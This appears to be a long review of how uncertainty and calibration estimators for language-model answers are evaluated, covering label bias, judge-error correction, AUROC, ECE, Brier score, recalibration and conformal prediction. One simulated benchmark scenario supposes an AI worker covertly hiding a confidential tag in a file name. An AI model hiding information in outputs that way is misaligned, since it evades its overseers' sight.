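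Of the six estimators, perplexity had the largest fall, from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584, on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the ROUGE figure gives 31%. Guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

However, the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. For Llama, three of the six estimators scored slightly or clearly better under the judge. The estimators' ranking also changed for both models. Under ROUGE, Eigenscore ranked first on Mistral's answers and eRank ranked first on Llama's, but under the judge, semantic entropy ranked first on both.

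Mistral was affected more because it wrote long answers even when told to be brief. On NQ-Open, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its answers right and the judge labelled 39.0% right, so most of the answers that the judge accepted must have failed under ROUGE. A detector that flagged long answers would have predicted many of those failures. Under ROUGE, length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, higher than any of the six estimators. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers added no information, but four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

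Five worked examples in the prompt, which showed the models what a short answer looks like, narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label. Wrong answers still tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so answer length remained a fair detector of errors. Its average AUROC was 0.69 for Mistral and 0.67 for Llama, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

These comparisons assume that the judge is the better grader. To check this, three people graded each of 200 Mistral answers. They agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE's. The researchers say they chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither figure applies to ordinary answers. That description is also puzzling, because both methods reportedly caught 96% of the wrong answers, which is impossible if they disagreed on every one. Santilli and colleagues' human check is stronger evidence. They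 drew 450 questions at random from three sets, had the model Qwen2.5-7B answer them, and collected four human grades per answer. Judge models again agreed best with the human graders.

### A bias shared by score and label

Labels with mistakes in them can still be useful, depending on what the mistakes are related to. Santilli and colleagues analyse two cases. In the first, label errors have nothing to do with the score. The measured AUROC then moves towards 0.5 by a predictable amount:

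measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Every estimator's score shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the best one still ranks first.

In the second case, the same property of an answer affects both the score and the label errors. Suppose that half of 100 answers are short and half are long, and that a fifth of each half is wrong. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so as a score it has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling software labels half of the correct long answers wrong and makes no other mistakes, it labels 40 answers wrong, 30 of them long, and 60 right, 40 of them short. Against these labels, length has an AUROC of 0.71.

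A useful score that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.60 under the formula, because half of the 40 answers labelled wrong are in fact right. The worthless score, measured at 0.71, would therefore rank above it. Testing 100,000 answers would not correct the ranking, because more data removes only chance variation. The proportions would stay the same, and the two measurements would settle more firmly on 0.71 and 0.60.

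Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight scoring methods on four models and four question sets, with seven ways of labelling. Length-based scores were competitive when labels were based on word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but came last when judge models did the labelling. The probability of the whole answer, which falls as answers get longer, also changed rank. One version of ROUGE-L avoids the length problem by checking only whether the reference's words appear in the answer. Its labels matched people's judgements better than those of the F1 version, but a model could score well on it by listing several answers.

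Like length, a model's mistakes can affect both the risk score and the label if the same model helps compute the score and also labels the answers. A wrong answer that repeats one of the model's misconceptions would then get a low risk score and a "right" label, making the estimator look better than it is. If the estimator is a classifier trained on labelled answers, label bias can affect its training as well as its testing.

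Length can also mislead when longer answers really are wrong more often. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators on four tasks, one of which used human labels. In that task, "hallucination" meant text that the supplied document contradicted or did not support. For Llama 2 13B, length was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hallucinations occurred in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. But among answers of similar length, the AUROC of length was only 0.54 to 0.57, so it would give a user almost no help in choosing which of two equally long summaries to check.

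Researchers can also make their own method look better, even unintentionally, by choosing how answers are labelled. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, searched for the labels that favoured each method most. Scoring answers by their lowest token probability ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of their tests when they averaged over several judges, and on 50% when they picked the most favourable labels. They recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate, though averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share.

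Later papers still use ROUGE thresholds. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, count an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5. They argue that this works like keyword grading in a short-answer exam and suits their short references, and they recommend other labels for long answers. Most of the answers they print are a few words long, so length bias may be small in their tests. But on each of three models, their method's average AUROC is only 0.002 to 0.003 higher than the best rival's. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the AUROC of a related detector, eRank, fell by 0.13 on Llama and 0.15 on Mistral when the labels changed, so such a small lead under one kind of label is weak evidence that their method is better.

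Other researchers try several thresholds. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) uses values from 0.1 to 0.5, and *FUSE* (2026) repeats its test at several thresholds. This shows that a result does not depend on one arbitrary threshold. It doesn't rule out length bias, because the underlying score falls as answers get longer, whatever the threshold.

### Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

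Even a good judge can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a true error rate of 5%. The judge flags 90% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the right ones (its specificity). It flags 450 wrong answers and 475 right ones, 925 in total, so the measured error rate is 9.25% and more than half of the flagged answers are right.

An estimator that correctly gave all these answers a 5% risk would seem to understate the risk by almost half. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, they also make the estimator seem worse at ranking answers. By the formula above, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.69.

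This judge overstates error rates below one third, because right answers are then so common that its false alarms outnumber the wrong answers it misses. It understates error rates above one third. For example, it would report a true rate of 60% as 56%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the judge flags, here 5%:

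true error rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%, which is the true rate.

The correction requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. It also treats human grades as the truth, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured on answers that people have graded. It assumes that both rates stay the same on the new answers, although the share of wrong answers may change.

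Small errors in those rates have large effects when few answers are wrong. If the judge's specificity were really 93%, the same measured 9.25% would correspond to a true rate of 2.7%. If people had graded 200 right and 200 wrong answers to measure the judge, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would be roughly 2% to 8% by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, however many answers the judge then labelled. Grading 400 randomly chosen answers by hand, without the judge, would give a narrower interval of about 3% to 7%. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With this correction, none of the seven judges they tested there beat human grading alone for the same number of human labels, though one did on an easier benchmark.

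The assumption that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are constant often fails when the answering model changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 1.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

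A judge that misses most errors is worse still. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge monitoring agents that handled transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. The paper concludes that the true defect rate cannot be inferred from a near-zero rate reported by such a judge.

The correction also applies only to rates. It gives an estimate of 500 wrong answers but doesn't show which 475 of the 925 flagged answers are false alarms, so it does not fix an AUROC computed from those labels.

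### Ambiguous questions, old references and long answers

Some labels are wrong because the question has more than one answer. "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" could refer to the draft or the published book. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it with apparent confidence, so these answers get lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers do. If the reference answer follows the other reading, the model's answer is labelled wrong and its low risk score counts against the estimator. Testers can avoid this by accepting a correct answer to any reasonable reading. The AmbigQA dataset makes this possible for part of NQ-Open by listing a separate answer for each reading (*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, 2026).

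Reference answers also go out of date. Wang and colleagues print an NQ question that asks when the East last won the NBA All-Star Game, with 2014 as the reference answer. The East won again in 2024, so a model with current knowledge would be marked wrong. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) excluded questions whose answers depend on the date. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test then doesn't cover a kind of question that users ask.

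Errors in the reference answers limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. For *ListQA* (2026), a second person checked every question and answer, but an audit of 481 of them still found errors in 8, or 1.7%, mostly because of ambiguous wording. A perfect model could therefore appear wrong on 1.7% of such questions, so the test could not confirm an estimator's stated risk of 1%. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found a much higher error rate, about 42% of the items examined, in two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic. Correcting those errors raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

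A long answer can contain both true and false claims. In the task that Agnimo and colleagues tested with human labels, the whole answer counts as wrong if a single passage is unsupported. This rule suits a user who can't tolerate any error.

For another task, each answer was split into claims, and a judge checked each claim against Wikipedia. The answer's grade combines the share of its claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, relative to a quota of 32. Answers graded below 0.5 count as errors, so an estimator tested on these labels has to predict whether an answer is too short as well as whether its claims are false. For example, an answer with eight claims, all true, scores 0.4 and counts as an error, while an answer with 16 true and 16 false claims scores 0.5 and does not.

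When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the judge for this task, the new one labelled fewer answers as hallucinated, but the estimators performed about as well as before. The two judges ranked the answers' quality similarly and differed mainly in strictness. Changing the judge can therefore change the error rate that testers use to check a stated probability or a limit, even if claims about ranking still hold.

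## How ranking and calibration are measured

Once every test answer has a stated risk and a correctness label, measuring an estimator is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an estimator gave 600 answers a 5% risk of error and another 400 a 30% risk. The labels show that 60 answers in the first group (10%) and 80 in the second (20%) are wrong. The estimator ranked the two groups correctly, but its 5% was too low and its 30% too high. These two mistakes nearly cancel across all 1,000 answers, where the average stated risk is 15% and the observed error rate is 14%.

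The common measures give this estimator quite different marks, because each depends on a different property of the numbers.

### AUROC and the error curve

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher risk + half the ties) / all pairs

The example has 140 wrong answers and 860 right ones, which make 120,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher risk in 43,200 pairs, and the two risks are equal in 58,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (43,200 + 29,000) / 120,400, or 0.60.

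AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. If the estimator had given the two groups risks of 98% and 99%, its AUROC would still be 0.60. The measure also averages over every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use, and it doesn't depend on how common errors are. A user who checks all 400 answers in the riskier group will catch 57% of the errors, but four out of five of those answers will be correct.

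Some researchers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (20% here), and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags (57%). Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so the baseline in this example is 0.14 rather than 0.5.

For a system that can decline to answer, a curve of selective error rate against answer rate is more useful. The system answers the lowest-risk questions first. In the example, the error rate is 14% when it answers every question, 12.5% when it answers 80% of them and 10% when it answers 60%. Declining more questions doesn't lower the error rate further, because the remaining 600 answers all have the same risk.

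The area under this curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. It is 0.109 in the example, and a random order would give 0.14. But the area depends heavily on how often the model errs. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested an agreement score on DeepSeek-V3's answers to trivia questions. The score's AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and its area was 0.30. P(True), applied to the small model Qwen3-4B, ranked answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but had a worse area of 0.39 because Qwen3-4B got far more questions wrong.

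Agnimo and colleagues correct for this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which divides the estimator's improvement over random refusals by the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring. In the example, a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.010, so the ratio is (0.140 − 0.109) / (0.140 − 0.010), or 0.24.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram plots stated risk on the horizontal axis and observed error rate on the vertical axis. If an estimator is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point at 5% stated risk and 10% observed error lies above the diagonal because the estimator understates risk there, and the point at 30% stated and 20% observed lies below it because the estimator overstates risk. The diagram needs to show how many answers each point represents, or a point based on three answers will look as important as one based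 on 3,000.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average stated risk − observed error rate|

In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. This is seven times the gap between the overall averages, because the ECE uses absolute values, which prevent the two calibration errors from cancelling.

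Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example, the result would be 0.074. Scale AI reports this root-mean-square calibration error on its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. It computes the error from each model's own stated confidence, but ranks the models by accuracy. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, here 0.10.

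An estimator can score well on any of these measures without separating right answers from wrong ones. A constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. Estimators that differ a lot in usefulness can also have nearly the same ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared written confidence, agreement among repeated answers and a signal from inside the model. The researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated, but the ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to rank. Agreement still separated right from wrong answers much better than written confidence did.

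### The Brier score and log loss

Two other measures depend on both calibration and ranking. The Brier score is the average of (stated risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A wrong answer with a stated risk of 5% scores 0.95², or 0.9025, and a right one with the same stated risk scores 0.05², or 0.0025. Log loss is the average, over all answers, of −ln(stated risk) for each wrong answer and −ln(1 − stated risk) for each right one.

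Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an estimator gets its best expected score by stating the true risk. The table compares the original estimator with one that restates the risks as 10% and 20%, and with one that gives every answer a 14% risk:

| Stated risks | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.1235 | 0.418 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.1180 | 0.395 |
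| 14% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1204 | 0.405 |

The original estimator has some ability to rank, but it does worse than the constant 14% on both scores. This is because its poor calibration worsens the scores more than its ranking improves them.

A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates the two effects:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed risk, so lower is better. In the example it is 0.0055. Resolution measures how far the groups' error rates lie from the overall rate, so higher is better, and here it is 0.0024. Uncertainty depends only on the overall error rate, and is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which is 0.1235. Replacing each group's stated risk with its observed error rate removes the reliability term and leaves the other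 two unchanged.

This decomposition explains an odd result from Alves and Vermeersch. Their classifier ranked answers far better than the model's written confidence did, yet its Brier score was slightly worse (0.16 against 0.15) and no better than that of a constant prediction (0.16). The classifier's resolution was about five times that of the written confidence (0.064 against 0.012), but its reliability error was also larger (0.07 against 0.006). Recalibration can remove the reliability error, which would lower the Brier score to about 0.09 for the classifier and about 0.14 for the written confidence.

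Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because the uncertainty term usually dominates. An estimator that gives every answer the same probability of being wrong, equal to the overall error rate, scores 0.12 if 14% of answers are wrong and 0.03 if 3% are.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. Lowering the stated risk of a wrong answer from 1% to 0.1% increases its Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998, but increases its log loss from 4.6 to 6.9. A single wrong answer with a stated risk of zero makes the average log loss infinite. Testers avoid this by setting a minimum probability, and their choice affects the result. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that return decisions instead of text, uses a minimum of 0.0001, which limits the log loss for any one answer to 9.2. A minimum of 0.001 would limit it to 6.9.

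### Recalibration

The simplest kind of recalibration is a lookup table, such as one that restates 5% as 10% and 30% as 20%. Most estimators produce many different scores, so they need a formula or a curve.

Temperature scaling converts the risk p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a single number, T, and converts back. T is separate from the sampling temperature used when a model writes text, although the mathematics is similar. A T above 1 moves every risk towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves every risk away from it. This suits an estimator whose risks are all too extreme or all too cautious. It hardly helps in the example, where the low risk should rise and the high one should fall. The T that gives the lowest log loss is about 1.18, which turns the risks into 7.6% and 32.7%. The first is closer to the truth but the second is further away, and the ECE only falls from 0.070 to 0.066.

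Platt scaling multiplies a score by a slope, adds an offset, and treats the result as log-odds. If the score is the log-odds of the stated risk, a slope of 0.39 and an offset of −1.06 turn 5% into 10% and 30% into 20%. The score doesn't have to be a probability, so the method also works for entropies or similarity scores, but it can only produce an S-shaped curve.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. The software sorts the labelled answers by score. Wherever a group with higher scores has a lower error rate than the group before it, the software merges the two and gives them their combined error rate. In the example, the error rates already rise, so they stay at 10% and 20%. If the error rates had been 20% for the 600 answers and 10% for the 400, isotonic regression would have given all 1,000 answers a 16% risk. Because it can fit so many shapes, it needs more labelled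 answers than the other two methods.

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can assign the same probability to answers that had different scores, and these ties can change AUROC slightly.

All these methods need labelled answers that are separate from the test. The lookup table in the example has an ECE of zero because it gives each group its own observed error rate, which guarantees a zero ECE on those same answers, however few there are. On another 1,000 answers from the same source, the expected ECE would be about 0.017, because the fitted rates and the new rates both vary by chance. The problem can be much worse with small groups. A group of 20 answers can easily contain no errors by chance, and the table would then give that group a risk of zero. The first error in that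 group in a later test would make the log loss infinite.

*TypedBench* fits a temperature on half of its items and tests it on the other half. It discards the fit if a model gets every item in the first half right, because the best temperature would then approach zero and turn every confidence into near-certainty.

An estimator that learns from labelled answers, such as a classifier, ideally needs separate sets of those answers for training, recalibration and testing.

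### How bins and small samples distort ECE

In the example only two risks occur, so the groups are obvious. A real estimator may give every answer a different risk, so the tester must group the answers into ranges of risk, called bins. Wide bins let overestimates and underestimates of risk cancel. If one bin ran from 0% to 50%, it would contain all 1,000 answers in the example, and the ECE would be |0.15 − 0.14|, or 0.01 instead of 0.07.

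Narrow bins create the opposite problem. Even if every stated risk is exactly right, a small group's observed error rate will differ from its average stated risk by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE uses their absolute values. Suppose a perfectly calibrated estimator gives risks close to 14%, and the answers are sorted into ten equally large groups. The true ECE is zero, but the expected measured ECE is about 0.09 with 100 answers, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

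An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. *TypedBench* estimates this by keeping a model's stated confidences, drawing new right-or-wrong labels at random as if those confidences were correct, and computing the ECE. It repeats this 200 times and averages the results to get the "null ECE". For a perfectly calibrated model, the ratio of measured ECE to null ECE should be about 1, though chance can raise it to about 1.5.

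In the example, the null ECE is about 0.012, so the measured 0.07 is about six times what chance would produce. With only 50 answers in the same proportions (3 errors among 30 and 4 among 20), the ECE would also be 0.07, but the null ECE would be 0.052. A ratio of about 1.35 is weak evidence that the estimator is miscalibrated.

*TypedBench* also reports a smooth calibration error, which uses gradual weights instead of bins, so a tiny change in a score can't move an answer from one group to another. Such measures still vary by chance in small samples.

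Confidence intervals show how much a result might vary. For a single group, testers can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. In the example, the 95% interval is 7.8% to 12.7% for the group with a stated risk of 5%, and 16.4% to 24.2% for the group with a stated risk of 30%. Neither interval contains the stated risk, so the estimator is wrong about both groups. For ECE, Brier score and AUROC, a common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test answers with replacement and recomputes the measure each time. Resampling adds its own noise, so the bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE.

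A bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow if it treats related answers as independent. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks, then had them attempt each one several times. Ten attempts at one task carry less information than single attempts at ten tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The researchers therefore resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together.

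### Comparisons of estimators

Ou and colleagues (June 2026) compared 21 estimators on five models: two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions, school arithmetic and 164 programming problems. The table gives AUROC and ECE for four scores on the trivia questions when the models answered without written reasoning:

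| Score | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | Qwen3-4B: ECE | Llama 3.2 3B: AUROC | Llama 3.2 3B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Stated probability | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Of the four methods, P(True) was the best at ranking Qwen's answers but the worst calibrated on them. On Llama's answers, it was the best calibrated but ranked them no better than chance. Only semantic entropy had a decent AUROC on both models. The high ECEs are unsurprising, since most of these scores were not designed as probabilities and had not been recalibrated.

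Letting a model reason in writing before answering also changed the results substantially. When Qwen3-1.7B had to answer immediately, it got nearly all the arithmetic problems wrong, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46. With reasoning, the model got about 70% right and the AUROC rose to 0.74. Reasoning brought no such gain on average on the programming problems. Because there were so few of these problems, the margins of error are around ±0.05, too wide to separate most of the methods.

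Ou and colleagues rank two agreement scores, Deg and EigV, first overall, but some of the figures behind this ranking can't be right. For Llama 3.2 1B on arithmetic, the paper gives EigV an ECE of 0.38 and a Brier score of 0.07. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE on the same answers, which is about 0.14 here. The comparison with stated probabilities on arithmetic is also doubtful, because the results for Qwen3-4B imply an error rate of about 95% for most scores but a much lower one for stated probabilities, so they can't all have been tested on the same answers. The AUROCs of the agreement scores on trivia are better evidence. Deg's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.84 on the four small models but only 0.57 on DeepSeek-V3.

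Agnimo and colleagues (May 2026) asked whether an estimator that works well in one setting also works well in another. They ranked their 46 estimators by AUROC in each of 12 combinations of task and model, using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The tasks covered faithfulness to a document, long factual answers, short factual questions, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should refuse to answer.

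Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the estimators agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between rankings for the same model on different tasks, the average tau was 0.09 to 0.13. A tau of 0.13 means that two estimators keep the same order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between rankings for different models on the same task, the average was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short questions, but about 0.3 for the other two tasks. Results for one kind of question are therefore a poor guide to choosing an estimator for another.

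Two estimators combined good average performance with fairly stable ranks. One, claim-conditioned probability, uses an entailment model to check whether the tokens the language model nearly chose would have changed the meaning of a claim. The other, CocoaMSP, adjusts the probability of the whole answer according to how much the answer differs from sampled alternatives. Both rank answers in much the same order as the unadjusted probability of the answer, which requires no extra computation.

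The worst estimators were easier to predict than the best. Methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal states and flag unusual ones often ranked near the bottom, and two of them ranked in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that false answers needn't look unusual, because the model produces them in the same way as true ones.

Newer models may behave differently from the three that Agnimo and colleagues tested, which are several years old. Their only dataset with human labels limited them to these models.

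### Testing against known probabilities

Every measure so far compares stated risks with outcomes, because nobody knows the true risk of a real answer. For *ProbabilityBench* (October 2026), Dai, Tang and colleagues built simulated cases whose true probabilities follow from the simulation's rules. Models read short memos and estimate the probability that a paper will be accepted, that a company will default, or that an AI worker has hidden a secret in a file name.

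In the last of these, the worker files a report under a random 16-letter name. Half the time, it replaces one letter of the name with a confidential one-letter tag, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo narrows the tag down to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. A match is certain if the worker hid the tag, and has an 8 in 26 chance of occurring if it didn't. The probability that the worker hid the tag is therefore 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 76.5%.

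With the true probability known, the researchers can measure how far a model's estimate lies from it in each case. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The average KL is the part of the log loss that a better estimate could avoid. If every answer in the running example had a true risk of either 10% or 20%, the average KL would be 0.418 − 0.395, or 0.023, and the remaining 0.395 would be unavoidable. On real data the two parts can't be separated, which makes log losses from different tasks hard to compare. In the company-default cases, even perfect estimates have a log loss of 0.09 when the memo includes all eight relevant facts, and 0.37 when it omits two.

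The main comparison covered eight decision models, such as Jev, which return a probability directly, and eight models that generate text. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then judged 900 new cases per simulation. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two simulations. Decision models were much cheaper and took ten of the fourteen places on the frontier, which includes a model only if no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

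More examples didn't always help. On the paper acceptance task, going from no examples to 50 lowered Jev's KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a text-generating model.

Dai and colleagues also used the true probabilities to test multicalibration error, which is the largest calibration gap, weighted by group size, across many overlapping groups. The true probabilities have no calibration error, but the multicalibration error computed for them from sampled outcomes was above zero at every sample size tried. It shrank as the samples grew. The same upward bias affects ECE, and taking the largest of many gaps makes it worse.

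These results concern events described in a memo, not mistakes in a model's own answers. The memos follow fixed templates, and a model has to work out the simulation's rules from a few examples. A low KL therefore reflects skill at learning those rules as well as accurate reporting of uncertainty.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Three studies published between August and November 2026 tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that calibration varied widely by task.

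*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports the best result. It compared each model's average stated confidence with its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on generated faces. The gap was 0.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Their Brier scores, 0.073 and 0.070, were the best in the study. Most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick by 29 points. But a gap between averages is a weak test of calibration. In the running example, the gap is only one point even though both stated risks are badly off.

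GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on questions that it answered as an agent, looking for evidence itself. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers 90 or higher. On the standard version of the test, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, which implies an error rate of 1.5%, but 17.1% of them were wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 11% to 25%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. When the evidence was harder to find, average confidence in this range was almost the same (98.4%), and 18.6% of the answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels.

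The largest gap appeared in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then tried to prove or disprove them over about three weeks. After removing conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, the researchers had 87 left. The model settled nine of them, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean:

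| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but the actual success rate was 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, almost equal to the gap between these averages, because the model was overconfident in every range. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

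The design accounts for part of this gap. The list could include only conjectures with a stated chance of success of at least 50%, so even forecasts of exactly 50% would have been about 40 points too high. Choosing the conjectures that look most solvable also tends to select those whose difficulty the model has underestimated. The model also had to predict whether it would succeed at a task, which may be harder than judging an answer it has already written.

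The forecasts still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, though, the 95% interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. That interval is probably too narrow, because five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely linked problems.

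## How coverage and error limits are guaranteed

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee even when a model's stated probabilities are far off. It uses scores only to rank answers, and sets the cutoff using labelled examples. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. It usually outputs a set of possible answers, and the guarantee applies to coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

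### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the data that trained the model. Suppose a user wants 90% coverage, so the allowed miss rate α is 0.1, and has n = 500 questions with known answers. The procedure is:

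1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a question. For multiple-choice questions, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the option.
2. Compute the score of the right answer to each of the 500 calibration questions.
3. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α) and round up. Here 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which gives 451.
4. Use the 451st smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

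If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 18%, 9% and 3%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 96%, the set contains only that option, and if it gives the four options 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, the set contains all of them.

The proof assumes only that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The score of the right answer to the new question is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501 scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when its score is among the lowest 451, which has a probability of 451/501, or 90.02%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

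This argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the score, but a better score makes the sets smaller. With random scores, coverage would still be 90%, and each option would have a 90% chance of being in the set, so the average set would contain 3.6 of the four options.

Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) points out that exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes what can come next. The guarantee can fail if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

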